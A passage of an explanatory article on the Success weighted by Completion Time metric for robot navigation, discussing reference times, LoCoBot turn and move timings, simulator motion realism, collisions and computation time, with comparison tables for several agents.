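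Both agents were much slower than the reference. On the first route, the unicycle agent travelled 5.78 m, which would take 23 seconds at full speed, but it took 42 seconds. Turning on the spot probably took up some of the extra time, as did the physical robot's delays in responding to commands and speeding up. RRT*-Unicycle assumes that the robot reaches any permitted speed instantly, so an SCT of 1 may be impossible on this robot.

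Measurements by Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021), in *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments*, show how much time a LoCoBot can lose by stopping and starting. They timed turns of 30° to 180° and straight moves of 0.25 to 2.75 m, and fitted these formulas, with the angle $\phi$ in degrees and the distance $x$ in metres:

$$t_{\text{turn}} = 2.23 + 0.108\,\phi + 0.000358\,\phi^2, \qquad t_{\text{move}} = 0.362 + 4.2\,x$$

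Every turn takes more than 2 seconds, regardless of its angle. A robot that turns 60° and then drives 2 m takes 18.8 seconds with two actions, but 22.9 seconds with two 30° turns and eight 0.25 m moves. The SPL is the same in both cases.

These fixed delays may help explain why driving curves saved so much time in the apartment. The point-turn agent takes only 10% longer than the unicycle agent in the first example, which assumes instant changes of speed and a turning speed of 30° per second, but it took 54% longer on the real robot. Krantz and colleagues used different control software, so their exact timings may not apply.

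### Which robot sets the standard

Yokoyama and colleagues scored the point-turn agents against the fastest time for a unicycle agent. Even a point-turn agent that navigates perfectly will therefore usually score below 1, so the 72% in simulation doesn't mean the agent navigated badly. In the first example, the agent that turns first gets 0.79 against a unicycle reference but would get 1.00 against a point-turn reference.

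Yokoyama and colleagues chose a common reference so that they could compare the agents' speeds directly. This makes sense here because the same robot can drive in either way, and someone choosing its control software wants to know which program reaches the goal fastest. Studying how well an agent uses the actions it has would require a separate reference for each set of actions.

Krantz and colleagues replaced the unicycle reference with a point-turn one based on their LoCoBot timings, and extended the planner to buildings with several floors. They tested two agents that follow written directions. One chooses a point up to 2.75 m away and drives straight to it, and took about 8 actions per route. The other always moves 0.25 m in the direction it chooses, and took about 33. The agent with short steps had the higher SPL, but its SCT was 11%, compared with 23% for the other. Krantz and colleagues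 estimated these completion times from the timing formulas because they did not run the routes on a robot.

SCT also depends on the robot's speed limits, so comparing different robots by SCT can be misleading. Suppose two robots each drive 4 m in a straight line. The first drives at its top speed of 0.25 m/s and arrives after 16 seconds, with an SCT of 1. The second has a top speed of 1 m/s but drives at half that speed, so it arrives after 8 seconds with an SCT of 0.5. The first robot scores higher because SCT measures how fully each robot used its abilities, but a user waiting for a delivery would prefer the second.

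The simulator's model of motion matters as well. Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, trained three PointGoal agents for a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s. The first used the standard actions of moving 25 cm and turning 10°. The other two issued speed commands. One trained in a simulator where speeds changed instantly, and the other in one that copied the real robot's acceleration and braking. Bono and colleagues then tested all three under realistic motion.

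| Agent | Test conditions | Success rate | SPL | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | as in training | 92.7% | 81.7% | 30.3% |
| Speed commands, instant changes | as in training | 98.0% | 74.2% | 58.9% |
| Speed commands, realistic motion | as in training | 97.4% | 82.2% | 51.0% |
| Fixed steps | realistic motion | 58.2% | 48.2% | 16.8% |
| Speed commands, instant changes | realistic motion | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

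When the agents are tested under their training conditions, the agent that can change speed instantly ranks last by SPL and first by SCT. That agent almost always failed once the simulator moved it realistically. Its high SCT came from manoeuvres that the real robot couldn't perform. SPL doesn't reveal this problem either, but SCT is especially vulnerable to it because SCT rewards fast driving, where acceleration and braking matter most.

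Bono and colleagues also simplified the reference. They calculated a lower bound on the time from the robot's acceleration and speed along the straight segments of the shortest path, instead of planning the fastest route. This is much easier to compute, but even the best possible agent may score below 1, by an amount that varies with the route.

### Near misses, contact and caution

SCT has the same all-or-nothing success factor as SPL, so it gives no credit for near misses and is noisy for the same reason.

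SCT also has no term for contact, so a collision lowers the score only if it delays the robot or makes it fail. Yokoyama and colleagues ran their main simulation experiments with the 2019 Habitat settings, which allow sliding, so an agent that clipped a wall lost little time. This may have helped the unicycle agents more, since they were often moving forward while they turned. In the robot tests, the agents had trained without sliding and the unicycle agent was still faster, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on sliding.

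Bono and colleagues compared a conventional planner that used a map with their trained agent on a real robot in an office. The planner succeeded in 80% of 20 episodes, with an SCT of 26.2%, while the agent succeeded in 55%, with an SCT of 11.2%. The planner was faster but collided far more often, partly because its map left out thin obstacles that its laser scanner missed. Bono and colleagues point out that none of their metrics measured collisions.

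*CrossTracer* (2026) uses a similar score, Success-weighted by Task Time, but counts a trial as a failure if the robot hits an obstacle. This removes any advantage from scraping past furniture, but even the lightest touch gives the trial a score of zero.

Robots that slow down to avoid collisions can lose points under SCT. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines on Edge Hardware* (2026), a four-legged robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s averaged 0.38 to 0.48 m/s because it slowed in curves and near obstacles. It reached its goal in all 20 trials. If SCT's reference time assumed top speed throughout, the robot would lose between 4% and 24% of the score even on the shortest path. The paper reports SPL and completion time separately, which avoids penalizing the robot for slowing down.

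### Adding the time spent computing

The 2021 simulations advanced one second per action, no matter how long the agent took to choose it. Lee and colleagues instead run the simulator in real time, so SCT includes the time the agent spends computing. The agent has 500 seconds to find an object instead of 500 actions. The reference time is how long it would take to drive the shortest path at top speed, with no allowance for turning.

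This reference makes the score easy to interpret. If $\ell$ is the shortest length, $p$ the travelled length, $v$ the top speed and $C$ the completion time, the time ratio in a successful episode is

$$\frac{\ell/v}{C} = \frac{\ell}{p}\times\frac{p/C}{v}$$

as long as the agent's path is at least as long as the shortest one. The first factor is the path ratio from SPL, and the second is the robot's average speed as a fraction of its top speed. Dividing SCT by SPL therefore gives a rough estimate of how much of its top speed a robot achieved. The table does this for three agents on HM3D v1, all running in real time on the same graphics card.

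| Agent | Success rate | SPL | SCT | SCT divided by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNav | 61.8% | 30.4% | 14.1% | 0.46 |
| VLFM | 51.3% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 0.30 |
| BeliefMapNav | 27.3% | 18.7% | 1.5% | 0.08 |

RTNav and VLFM have almost the same SPL, but RTNav maintained a speed about 50% higher. It runs its camera processing, mapping and steering in parallel, so the robot can keep driving while a slower model selects the next place to search. BeliefMapNav succeeded in 65.5% of episodes when the simulator paused for its computations. When the simulator didn't pause, it averaged about 2 cm/s and often ran out of time.

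On HM3D-OVON, SPL and SCT rank RTNav and VLFM in opposite orders. VLFM has the higher SPL, 23.7% against 21.1%, but RTNav has the higher SCT, 7.8% against 5.4%. RTNav also succeeded more often, 44.6% against 38.2%, so its higher SCT isn't due to speed alone.

On HM3D v2, RTNav's SCT fell only modestly, from 14.1% on the fastest hardware to 12.7% on a small computer designed for robots, while its success rate stayed at 72%. This is probably because RTNav rarely has to wait for its slowest model. Slower hardware would affect an agent much more if it waited for a large model before every action.

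The choice of reference also matters when comparing papers, because two papers can use the name SCT for scores computed with different references. In the first example, the agent that turns first takes 22 seconds. It would score 0.79 against Yokoyama and colleagues' reference, but 0.73 against Lee and colleagues', which is the 16 seconds needed to drive 4 m at top speed.

*Hydra-Nav* (2026) calls its version Success weighted by Operation Time. This metric adds the model's computing time to a fixed time for each action, such as 1 second for a step forward, so it can be used with an ordinary simulator that waits for the agent. But it can't account for a robot that keeps moving on an old command while its model computes. Lee and colleagues' simulator reproduces this, so a slow agent may drive past a doorway before its model outputs the command to turn.
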